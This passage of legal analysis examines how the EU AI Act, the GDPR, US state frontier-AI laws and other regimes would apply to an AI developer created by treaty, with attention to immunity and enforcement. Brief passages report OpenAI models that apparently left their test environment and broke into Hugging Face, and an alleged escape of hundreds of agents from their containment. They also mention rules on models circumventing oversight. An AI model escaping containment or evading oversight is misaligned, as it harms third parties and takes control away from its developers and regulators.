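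CERN has no adequacy decision. *Does CERN have a GDPR adequacy decision?* (2024), another Zenodo help page, says that one would affect CERN's privileges and immunities. The patent organization's adequacy decision, adopted seven months later, suggests that it would not, at least in law. In that decision, the Commission acknowledged the organization's immunities and counted them as protection against requests from governments. CERN might still dislike having to answer the Commission's questions every four years. Without a decision, a French university that wants to send CERN a file on its visiting students has to arrange safeguards or find an exception, although it could send the patent office the same kind of file without either.

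## Whether the EU AI Act covers a developer created by treaty

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Like the GDPR, it mentions international organizations without explicitly stating whether they have to comply. But it comes closer to an answer than the GDPR does, because one of its exclusions refers to international organizations that fall within its scope.

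The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a working application that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. Chatbots and programs that rank job applicants are examples. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can perform a wide range of tasks and is used inside such applications. A developer created by treaty would probably make both.

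The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The changes took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amended text, as set out in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the earlier wording on international organizations but gives the European Commission new powers to inspect.

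### What makes an organization a provider

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency "or other body" that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then does one of two things under its own name:

- It places the system or model on the market. This means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free.
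- It puts the system into service. This means supplying an AI system for its first use, either directly to the user or "for own use in the Union". The phrase covers systems but not models.

A developer created by treaty would have legal personality, so it could fit this definition of a provider just as a body created by national law could. But training a model doesn't by itself make anyone a provider.

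Article 2(1) sets out whom the Act covers. The main groups are:

- providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service in the EU, wherever the providers are based
- deployers based in the EU, meaning those who use an AI system in their work
- providers and deployers based elsewhere, if the output of their AI systems is used in the EU.

An organization therefore can't avoid the Act just by choosing a seat outside the EU. A developer in Geneva that sells access to its model in Paris has the same basic duties as one in Lyon.

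### Defense, science and work before release

A treaty-created developer might try to rely on three general exclusions, for defense, scientific research and work before release.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. Veber points to a recital under which a military system comes back into scope if someone uses it even temporarily for civilian or humanitarian purposes. Article 2(3) also protects the member states' powers over national security, including when they entrust a task to another body. EU governments could use this provision to shield a particular security project at the developer from the Act, but it would be hard to apply to a civilian research program whose members include countries outside the EU.

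Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The test applies to each system or model, not to the organization, so a treaty that calls the developer a research organization would not by itself exclude everything the developer makes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behavior, as an example of what the exclusion is for. A general assistant that the staff also use to draft contracts and screen job applications would not qualify.

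Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion covers the training run and laboratory tests, but not tests in real-world conditions. It ends when the developer puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include the developer's own use.

### What the narrow exclusion for international organizations implies

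Article 2(4) is the only exclusion that names international organizations. It applies when they use AI systems in cooperation with the EU or its member states on law enforcement or judicial matters, provided they adequately protect people's fundamental rights. Veber suggests that the drafters had Europol in mind, but Interpol seems a better example because Europol is an EU agency.

This narrow exclusion supports an argument that the Act otherwise covers international organizations. If it covered none, the drafters would not have needed to exclude some of them for police cooperation, or to attach a condition. The argument is stronger than most of its kind because the exclusion is for "international organisations falling within the scope of this Regulation pursuant to paragraph 1". The drafters evidently thought that some organizations would meet the ordinary tests in Article 2(1). The GDPR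 has no comparable phrase.

Opponents can reply that the phrase is conditional and could refer only to organizations that have no immunity or have accepted EU law, leaving open which ones those are. They can also invoke the duty to interpret EU law consistently with member states' treaty obligations, although Article 351, which protects older treaties, would not help a developer founded now.

The same sentence of Article 2(4) also covers the public authorities of non-EU countries. For example, a foreign police force might use an AI system to analyze evidence for a French investigation. The drafters treated that force as potentially within the Act's scope, although it would normally have state immunity if the Commission tried to fine it. So a body can be within the Act's scope and still be immune from its enforcement. This result fits with consistent interpretation, since a court can respect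 immunity by limiting only the Act's enforcement powers.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems used by the EU's own institutions, and Article 100 caps the institutions' fines at €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches. This might matter to a joint undertaking, a research body set up under EU law. The Act has no special supervisor or scale of fines for international organizations. Either the drafters expected the ordinary rules to apply to these organizations or, as seems likelier, they gave little thought to how anyone would supervise them. Even the second explanation would not override the text of Article 2(4).

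On the better reading, the Act can apply to an international organization that meets the tests in Article 2(1). The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

### How far immunity blocks the Act

Veber argues that immunity prevents enforcement even where the Act applies. This is persuasive for the UN agencies she studied, whose immunities rest on widely ratified treaties. At one point she also concludes that their immunities "foreclose the application" of EU data and AI rules, but her reasons support only the claim that immunity prevents enforcement.

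She also admits that it isn't entirely clear how the Court of Justice would decide such a case, because the Court has tended to put fundamental rights under EU law ahead of international obligations. She expects organizations to face informal pressure to comply to some extent.

Veber's conclusion may not fully apply to an AI developer. Lawyers disagree about how far an organization's immunity extends. Some limit it to what the organization needs for its functions. Others borrow a distinction from the law on foreign states, which are usually immune for governmental acts but not for commercial ones. Veber finds that immunity covers the delivery of food aid under either approach. It might not cover selling chatbot subscriptions to companies. A developer would need a treaty that states whether its immunity covers sales, since a general reference to its functions would make a dispute likely.

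### The patent office's own AI rules

The European Patent Office's AI policy of February 2025 takes note of the Act and of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, but states that neither is "legally binding on the EPO" (EPO, 2025). It cites the organization's administrative autonomy under Article 4(1) of the European Patent Convention as the reason. It mentions the organization's immunities separately, and only to state that the policy does not affect them.

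The argument from autonomy goes further than the one from immunity, because it would take the office outside the Act altogether. It resembles Jenks's view that international law governs an organization's internal affairs. The argument works reasonably well for software that helps examiners search old patents, but less well for tools that the office shares with others. The office supports national patent offices with AI tools and plans to develop "functional building blocks" with them. If it supplied such a tool to the German patent office, the German office would be a deployer under the Act, with no immunity from EU law, and the supplying office would look much like a provider.

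Although it denies that the Act binds it, the office copied a good deal of it. Its definition of AI is consistent with the Act's, as the policy itself notes. It promises not to use AI for most of the purposes that the Act prohibits, including:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behavior and then treating them unfairly
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet
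- inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

The list of high-risk uses also follows the Act, adapted to the office. It covers recruitment and promotion, marking the exam for patent attorneys, and decisions on staff health insurance and home loans. High-risk systems need risk management, testing, good data, technical documentation, logs and human oversight.

Some changes favor the office as an employer. The Act bans sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as their political opinions, with an exception for law enforcement. The office's version of the ban has an exception for administrative investigations and disciplinary procedures. The office has had long disputes with its unions, so staff might want an outside body to supervise how it uses that exception. But the policy leaves supervision to the office's own departments and its Data Protection Board,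 and the President can approve changes to the policy.

The policy shows that an organization can adopt much of the Act without accepting the Commission as its supervisor. But it would be an incomplete template for an AI developer, because it mainly covers the use of AI in an office and has no equivalent of the Act's duties for those who release general-purpose models.

### A weather forecaster that releases AI models

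The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is a treaty body that already develops AI. It has headquarters in Reading, England, a data center in Bologna and offices in Bonn. In February 2025 it began using its own AI model, AIFS, in its regular forecasting service, and it publishes the trained weights for anyone to download.

The Act requires little of a model like AIFS, even if it applies. AIFS can only forecast the weather, so it isn't a general-purpose model. The forecasting service is presumably an AI system, and people throughout the EU use its output. But the Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or need a transparency notice. A system that produces ordinary weather forecasts is unlikely to meet any of those conditions.

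ECMWF is therefore a useful precedent for a treaty body that publishes AI models, but it provides little evidence about whether the Act's more demanding duties would bind one. To determine how local law applies at its sites, a lawyer would need to start with its agreements with Britain, Italy and Germany and check each one separately, because an applicable-law clause for the data center in Bologna would not determine which law applies to the staff in Bonn.

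### Duties for general-purpose models

A developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has four main duties under Article 53:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
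- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations, which is just over the threshold. A developer that set out to build advanced models would easily exceed it.

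The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it from cyberattack. A responsible treaty-created developer would want to do most of this anyway, but it might not accept the Commission as the judge of how well it did so, especially if some of its members were outside the EU.

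A provider outside the EU also has to appoint an authorized representative inside it. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and makes it available to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it has to resign and tell the AI Office why. This could leave a private firm with no immunity holding sensitive documents. The developer could argue, as the UN does about its data, that its documents stay inviolable whoever holds them, but it would be safer to settle this by treaty.

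### Which of the Commission's powers would meet immunity

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has separate powers over AI systems. Under the July amendments, the AI Office supervises most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and it may conduct on-site inspections.

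| Power | What the Commission may do | Obstacle at an immune developer |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request documentation and other information about a model | It can ask, but it can't search inviolable archives |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model and request access to it, including source code | None for a model that is open to the public; access to anything else needs consent |
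| Measures (Article 93) | Request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Immunity blocks enforcement against the developer |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Collection needs a waiver |
| Inspection (Article 75a) | Inspect remotely or on site in cases about AI systems | Inviolability keeps inspectors out without consent |

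The Commission's powers over information, evaluation and measures take the form of requests, but it can fine a provider that refuses, so for an ordinary company they are close to orders. An immune developer would receive the same requests without the same threat of a fine.

The clearest difference between a company and an international organization is in how inspections would work. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter business premises, the AI Office has to apply for it. The judge checks only that the planned measures aren't arbitrary or excessive. That permission would let inspectors enter a company's premises in Lyon, but not an international organization's inviolable site, because a French judge can't consent on the organization's behalf. The AI Office can also ask the French authorities to inspect for it, but they would need the organization's consent too.

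A developer funded by its member states may have little or no turnover, so the maximum fine would normally be €15 million. That is a large sum for a small research body but very little for one that spends billions on computing. The Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, but an organization that asked it to would risk accepting its jurisdiction over the case.

The Commission could still do quite a lot without coercion. It can test any model that the public can use. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing and safeguards before it requests access. A provider can also follow the Commission-backed code of practice to show that it complies. A treaty-created developer could take part in both without waiving its immunity, much as CERN answers questions from the French and Swiss regulators, although CERN has agreed by treaty to do so.

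Limited resources also constrain enforcement. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A unit of that size would probably deal with companies before starting a legal dispute with an organization that EU governments had helped to found.

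### Whether internal use counts

AI companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. A treaty-created developer might do the same with all its models for safety reasons. Whether the Act covers such internal use is unsettled. The fullest analysis, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) by Matteo Pistillo of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sets out arguments on both sides.

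The case for coverage is strong for AI systems. If a developer with a site in France builds a coding assistant and gives it to its engineers there, it has apparently put the system into service for its own use. It is also a deployer based in the EU. Pistillo adds that the Act applies if a developer runs a system outside the EU and its staff in the EU use the results.

General-purpose models are a harder case, because Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of these models also excludes any that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

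Pistillo offers three replies. One is that "placing on the market" could include a developer supplying a model to its own staff for business purposes. He concedes that this reading would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The reading also strains the ordinary meaning of "market".

His more persuasive reply relies on Recital 97, one of the passages that explain the Act's purpose and help courts interpret it. Under this recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A bare model can do little until someone connects it to tools, files and computing power, and a developer that does this has built a system. On this argument, almost any serious internal use would bring the model within the Act.

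He also argues that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act would then cover a modest internal system built on a narrow model but not a far more capable general-purpose model that the same developer uses internally.

The best argument for the other side is also in Recital 97, which states that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. A developer could use its model to tidy up its own code without meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55. This exemption would not cover using the model to decide which job applicants to interview, because that would affect people's rights.

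The two parts of the recital are reasonably consistent. Together, they treat internal use of a model inside a system as placing the model on the market unless the use is truly internal and harmless to outsiders. But a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out, and Article 2(1) refers only to the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds several ways the Act could cover internal use but calls key boundaries "untested". The Act probably covers internal systems. The Commission has a respectable argument that it also covers internal models, but a court could reject it.

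For a treaty-created developer, it matters most whether the Act's rules on AI models apply, because those rules contain the duties to evaluate dangerous abilities, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Act imposes few duties for an internal system unless the system is high-risk or interacts with the public.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, without human direction, left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If something similar happened at a developer that had never released a model, whether it had to report the incident to the EU would depend on how a court read Recital 97.

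Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models, so the Commission would have to rely on the arguments above. It has a stronger case if the developer later releases the model. Pistillo notes that the provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before it reaches the market. The Commission could therefore ask a provider what it had done about those risks during months of internal use.

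### Four ways a developer might operate

A laboratory in Geneva that trains very large models and uses them only on its own site isn't a provider under the EU AI Act, because it has placed no model on the EU market and put no system into service in the EU. It could train a model with a hundred times the Act's threshold amount of computation without having to notify the Commission.

The Act could still apply to the laboratory's AI systems if people used their output in the EU. If one of the systems wrote a risk assessment that the laboratory sent to the French government, Article 2(1), taken literally, would make the laboratory a deployer within the Act's scope. It would have few duties as a deployer, but it would have to label any AI-written text it published to inform people about a matter of public interest, unless a person had reviewed the text and someone took editorial responsibility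 for it. Having staff who worked from home in France would make a bigger difference, because the laboratory would then arguably be supplying a system for its own use in the EU.

If the developer uses its model internally at a site in France, it is probably both a provider and a deployer of AI systems. If it used one to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules, which the July amendments postponed, would apply from December 2, 2027. They would apply even if the servers were moved to Geneva, as long as the staff in France used the system.

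The developer's duties for the model depend on how the dispute over Recital 97 is resolved and on what the model does. If the model allocates computing time among universities in the member states, for example, the developer would be using it to provide a service to third parties and could hardly call the process purely internal. The developer might have a stronger claim to the exclusion for scientific research, but only for models that it built and used solely for that purpose.

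Inviolability matters most in this case because the model is not available to the public, so the Commission can't test it from outside. The Commission would need the developer's consent to examine the documentation or the model, or to enter the building. In practice it would know only what the developer chose to tell it, unless the founding agreement gave consent in advance, as ITER's headquarters agreement does for nuclear inspections.

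Suppose the developer publishes its trained model's weights on a website, where people in the EU can download them for free. Supplying a model for free can still count as placing it on the market, but only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". A developer with no customers or sales could argue that its releases don't meet this condition.

The argument is weaker than it looks because non-profit bodies can carry out commercial activity, according to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Pistillo uses to interpret the phrase. The guide defines commercial activity as activity in a business-related context. Whether a non-profit's activity meets that definition depends on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the body's intentions. Supplying a series of powerful models that companies build into their products would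 probably qualify, though releasing a single model alongside a scientific paper might not. Pistillo also points out that EU law isn't uniform, since the product liability directive is more generous to non-profit bodies that give away open-source software.

If the Act applies, its exemption for open models means the developer does not have to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer must meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 for an open model above the threshold.

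The Commission could easily examine such a model by downloading the weights and running its own tests. A recall would be nearly useless, whether or not the developer had immunity, because nobody can retrieve copies already saved.

The clearest case is a developer that runs the model on its own computers and charges companies and individuals in the EU to use it. It supplies the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, so it is a provider wherever it is based. If it also offers a chatbot, it must tell users they are dealing with an AI and mark the content the system generates.

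The developer could not plausibly claim any of the exclusions. The patent office's administrative autonomy argument wouldn't work either, because selling a product to a bank in Frankfurt isn't an internal matter. The developer would have to rely on its immunity, which is least secure for commercial sales unless the treaty expressly covers them.

Suppose the Commission buys a subscription, tests the model and finds that it gives usable help with making a biological weapon. The Commission can ask the developer to fix the problem and, if that fails, to withdraw the model from the EU. If the developer refuses and its immunity holds, the Commission can't collect a fine or enter the data center. It could still act against companies in the EU that resell the model or build it into their products, because they have no immunity.

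## Other national AI laws and the companies around the developer

Countries outside the EU have their own AI laws, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. If a developer created by treaty sells access to its model in a non-member country, that country has not agreed to give the developer immunity, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law requires it to. The country might therefore be able to enforce its AI law in full, if that law covers such a developer.

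Two American states have detailed laws on the most powerful AI models. California has SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and New York has the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is before Congress. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026.

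| Law | Whom it covers | A treaty-created developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "person" who trains a frontier model, with no definition of "person" | Left open |
| New York's RAISE Act | A "person", in a list ending "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert" | Probably excluded |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | "An entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" | Covered if it does business in or with the United States |
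| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Corporations, organizations, individuals and state bodies in the AI business | Probably covered if it does business affecting Korea |
| Switzerland and Britain | No general AI statute | No rule yet |

### What "person" means in California and New York

Both state laws regulate "frontier developers", meaning persons who train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

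The word "other" in New York's list implies that the corporations and associations named earlier are also nongovernmental. An organization that governments create and run doesn't easily fit the list. New York could argue that the developer is a "corporation", but that would mean ignoring the end of the sentence.

California's SB 53 has no such limit, although the phrase appeared in SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 uses "person" without defining it, and an organization that can own property and sign contracts fits the ordinary legal meaning. The developer could reply that California courts don't read general words in a statute to include government agencies if this would infringe sovereign powers. That argument would be weak for a body selling chatbot subscriptions, so the better reading seems to be that SB 53 covers the developer, but no court has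 decided the point.

The heavier duties in both states fall on large frontier developers, whose gross revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Neither law specifies whether contributions from member governments count as revenue.

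A smaller frontier developer must still publish a report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, so a treaty body with no sales could be required to send California a report but not be fined if it failed to.

New York's definition of a frontier developer also excludes a company that runs the developer's model in the state but didn't train it. A company that modified the model would apparently qualify only if its own training passed the threshold. A very powerful model could therefore operate in New York without anyone owing the act's duties for it.

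### Whether federal law displaces the state rules

As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what the federal government has tried instead. An executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Colorado had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it.

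EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law. EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the task force could still persuade a court that a particular state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

Congress could settle the matter. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors included a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill's July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In November Trahan, one of the sponsors, called for a version that would leave in place state laws that are more protective. The bill went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*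 (2026). It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

The FRONTIER Act would probably apply to a treaty-created developer more easily than the state laws do, because its definition of a frontier developer does not require the developer to be "nongovernmental". A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has revenues above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. A research body with modest sales could meet that test.

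A treaty could override state law for one organization without a general AI statute. Under the US Constitution, treaties override state law, though some need an act of Congress before courts will apply them. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the United States joined the developer's founding treaty and that treaty exempted the developer from local AI rules, it would override California's law, much as UN regulations override New York's.

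Without such a clause, immunity might not protect the developer's sales. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the main American statute on international organizations gives them the same immunity as foreign states, which generally have none for commercial activity in the United States. A treaty can grant more immunity, as the General Convention does for the UN.

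### South Korea, Switzerland and Britain

South Korea's act regulates "AI business operators". The definition includes organizations (*danche*) and state bodies as well as companies, so the developer's intergovernmental status wouldn't exclude it. Coverage would depend on whether the developer does business related to the AI industry. Selling access to a model clearly qualifies, but training one for research might not. The act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and it excludes AI that serves only national defense or security. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so enforcement would have little effect on a developer that spends billions on computing, even without immunity.

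Switzerland, the most likely host for a laboratory in Geneva, has chosen to regulate AI by amending existing laws sector by sector. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and asked for a draft of the necessary changes by the end of 2026. The Swiss data protection act already excludes organizations with immunity, and the drafters could copy that exclusion.

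The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Lord Holmes's private member's bill, introduced in March 2025, would have put duties on "any business" that develops, deploys or uses AI. Whether a treaty body is a business would again depend on what it sells. Until Parliament legislates, a developer in Britain would face general laws, such as those on data, safety at work and product liability, as far as its agreement with Britain leaves them in place.

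### Companies that bring the model to Europe

A government that can't enforce its AI law against the developer can still enforce it against the companies the developer deals with. The EU AI Act gives these companies different duties depending on what they do.

A company that builds the model into a product and sells it under its own name is the provider of that AI system, but not automatically of the model inside it. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer that first supplies its model to a company on the EU market is normally the model's provider. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from distribution and a company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company counts as the provider of the model as well as the system.

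A business that modifies the model can become the provider of the modified version, but its duties then cover only what it changed. The guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses one third of the computation that went into the original.

A company in the EU that imports a high-risk system carrying the developer's name must check that the developer has assessed the system and prepared the required documents. It must not sell the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. The importer therefore does some of the checking that a regulator can't do in Geneva.

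### A Danish company licenses the model

Suppose a developer in Geneva, created by treaty, trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. The developer licenses the model to a Danish company, which adapts it to rank job applicants and sells the tool under its own name to employers across the EU.

The developer has supplied the model in the EU for a fee, so the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk fall on the developer. The Danish company would take on model duties only if its adaptation used more than about 2 × 10^25 operations, and ordinary fine-tuning needs far less. But it is the provider of a high-risk system, with these main duties from December 2, 2027:

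| Duty of the Danish company | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Known failures and limits, and the results of evaluations |
| Keep technical documentation | The model's architecture, size, training method, and input and output formats |
| Examine data for bias and gaps | The origin of the training data and how the developer selected them |
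| Keep logs and allow human oversight | Instructions for integration, and access to logs if the developer hosts the model |
| Ensure accuracy and cybersecurity | Test results, and notice of weaknesses and updates |
| Report serious incidents | Prompt notice of faults that the developer or other customers find |
| Assess conformity, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system | All of the above |

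For recruitment tools the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. Its signature covers the whole system, including the part it licensed.

The developer's duty to inform companies that build on its model supports the Danish company's request for documents. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access.

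If the developer withholds the documents, the Danish company has several options, none of them entirely satisfactory:

1. It can test the model itself. This would show, for example, whether the tool ranks women lower than men with similar records. It wouldn't reveal what data the developer used.
2. It can complain to the AI Office, which can ask the developer for the information but can't collect a fine from an immune body.
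3. It can enforce the contract. A Danish court can't hear the claim without a waiver of immunity, so the company needs an arbitration clause, preferably with a right to end the licence and recover its fees.
4. It can keep the tool off the market.

If the company can't complete its documentation, the fourth option is the only lawful one. If it sells the tool anyway, the Danish authorities can order it to withdraw the tool and can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one.

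The penalty falls on the company using the model, although the developer caused the problem. The developer loses a licensee and perhaps its reputation with others. This puts almost no pressure on a developer unless it wants European companies to use its models.

The developer and the Danish company could also try to move the model duties to the company. A provider can be someone who has a model developed, so the company could commission a model from the developer and market it under its own name. It would then need records of the training run, the computation and energy used, and the safety tests. It would also have to evaluate and reduce systemic risks itself, which would be difficult without access to the weights and the developer's engineers. The AI Office could inspect the company's offices in Copenhagen, but the Commission might not accept a contract that changed only who was called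 the provider.

### Customers and suppliers

An employer that buys the Danish tool is a deployer and must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A public authority may not use a high-risk system of this kind unless it is in the EU's register, so European ministries could not use such a system if the developer sold it directly and refused to register it.

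If the tool sends applicants' data to the developer's servers in Geneva, the GDPR's transfer rules apply as well.

A chip exporter must follow its own country's export law whether or not the buyer is immune. US rules require licences for shipping advanced AI chips to many destinations, and restrictions can still apply after the sale. Having its seat in Switzerland would not guarantee the developer access to chips. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that exempted 18 allies from limits on large chip purchases but left Switzerland out. It abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A developer with members on opposite sides of an export dispute would be in a harder position, because the exporting government could make a licence conditional on who may use the machines.

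Cloud and power companies also remain under local law. If the developer rents a data center in France from an ordinary company, the owner needs building and environmental permits, and EU law requires it to report the center's energy use. The developer's rented rooms may be inviolable, but that protection does not extend to the owner's substation. The grid operator needs permits for the power line, as RTE does for CERN's proposed collider.

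### Training and internal use

The rules for licensees, importers and customers apply only when a model or its output leaves the organization. Some of the most serious risks arise earlier, while the developer is training a model or using it internally.

The Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI's test environment. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI and that the company took days to notice. California announced its own lawsuit in the Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

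If the same thing happened at a treaty-created developer, a regulator might have no licensee to demand documents from. The platform the agents broke into could ask the developer for compensation but couldn't sue it in a country that recognized its immunity. A bill in Congress that cites the break-in would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If the United States had granted the developer immunity, that immunity would also be an obstacle to such an order.

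California and New York address internal use more directly than the EU does. A large developer's framework must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. But a laboratory that keeps its model in Geneva has no obvious connection to California, and New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

Suppliers affect training because it requires chips and electricity. The lack of an export licence or a building permit can stop or delay a training run. But a power company has no duty to ask whether the developer can monitor its agents, and most conditions on chips concern who uses them rather than how carefully they are used.

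### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. States and the EU can join, but other international organizations can't, so the convention would not directly bind a developer created by treaty. It binds only parties that have ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe members.

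Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by its public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. It must also address the risks from other private actors, though it has more choice about how. A treaty-created developer fits neither group well, because it is neither a private actor nor an authority of any one member state. No clause in the convention governs how states vote in an organization's governing body.

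A duty to act through the organization would have to come from more general rules. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations, a member state is responsible if it takes advantage of the organization's powers to circumvent its own obligations, causing the organization to do something that would have been a breach if the state had done it. In *Waite and Kennedy*, the European Court of Human Rights warned that states can't free themselves from their human rights duties by giving work to an organization.

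If several governments voted to have the developer run an AI system for them that profiled asylum seekers in a way the convention forbids, the rule against circumvention would probably apply. That rule would be much harder to use against a government that only failed to propose safety rules for the developer's own research. The convention also doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

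The duties are clearer when a government uses the model itself. If a ministry in a state bound by the convention used the developer's model to decide welfare claims, it would have to assess the system's effects on human rights and give claimants a way to contest decisions. The ministry would need much the same documents as the Danish company and could refuse to use the model without them.

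## Writing the applicable-law terms for an international AI developer

Proposals for an international AI laboratory cover money, votes and computing power in detail, but rarely cover which law would apply inside it. The drafters of the founding agreement will have to settle that, possibly in a hurry. On December 2, 2026, seven EU countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

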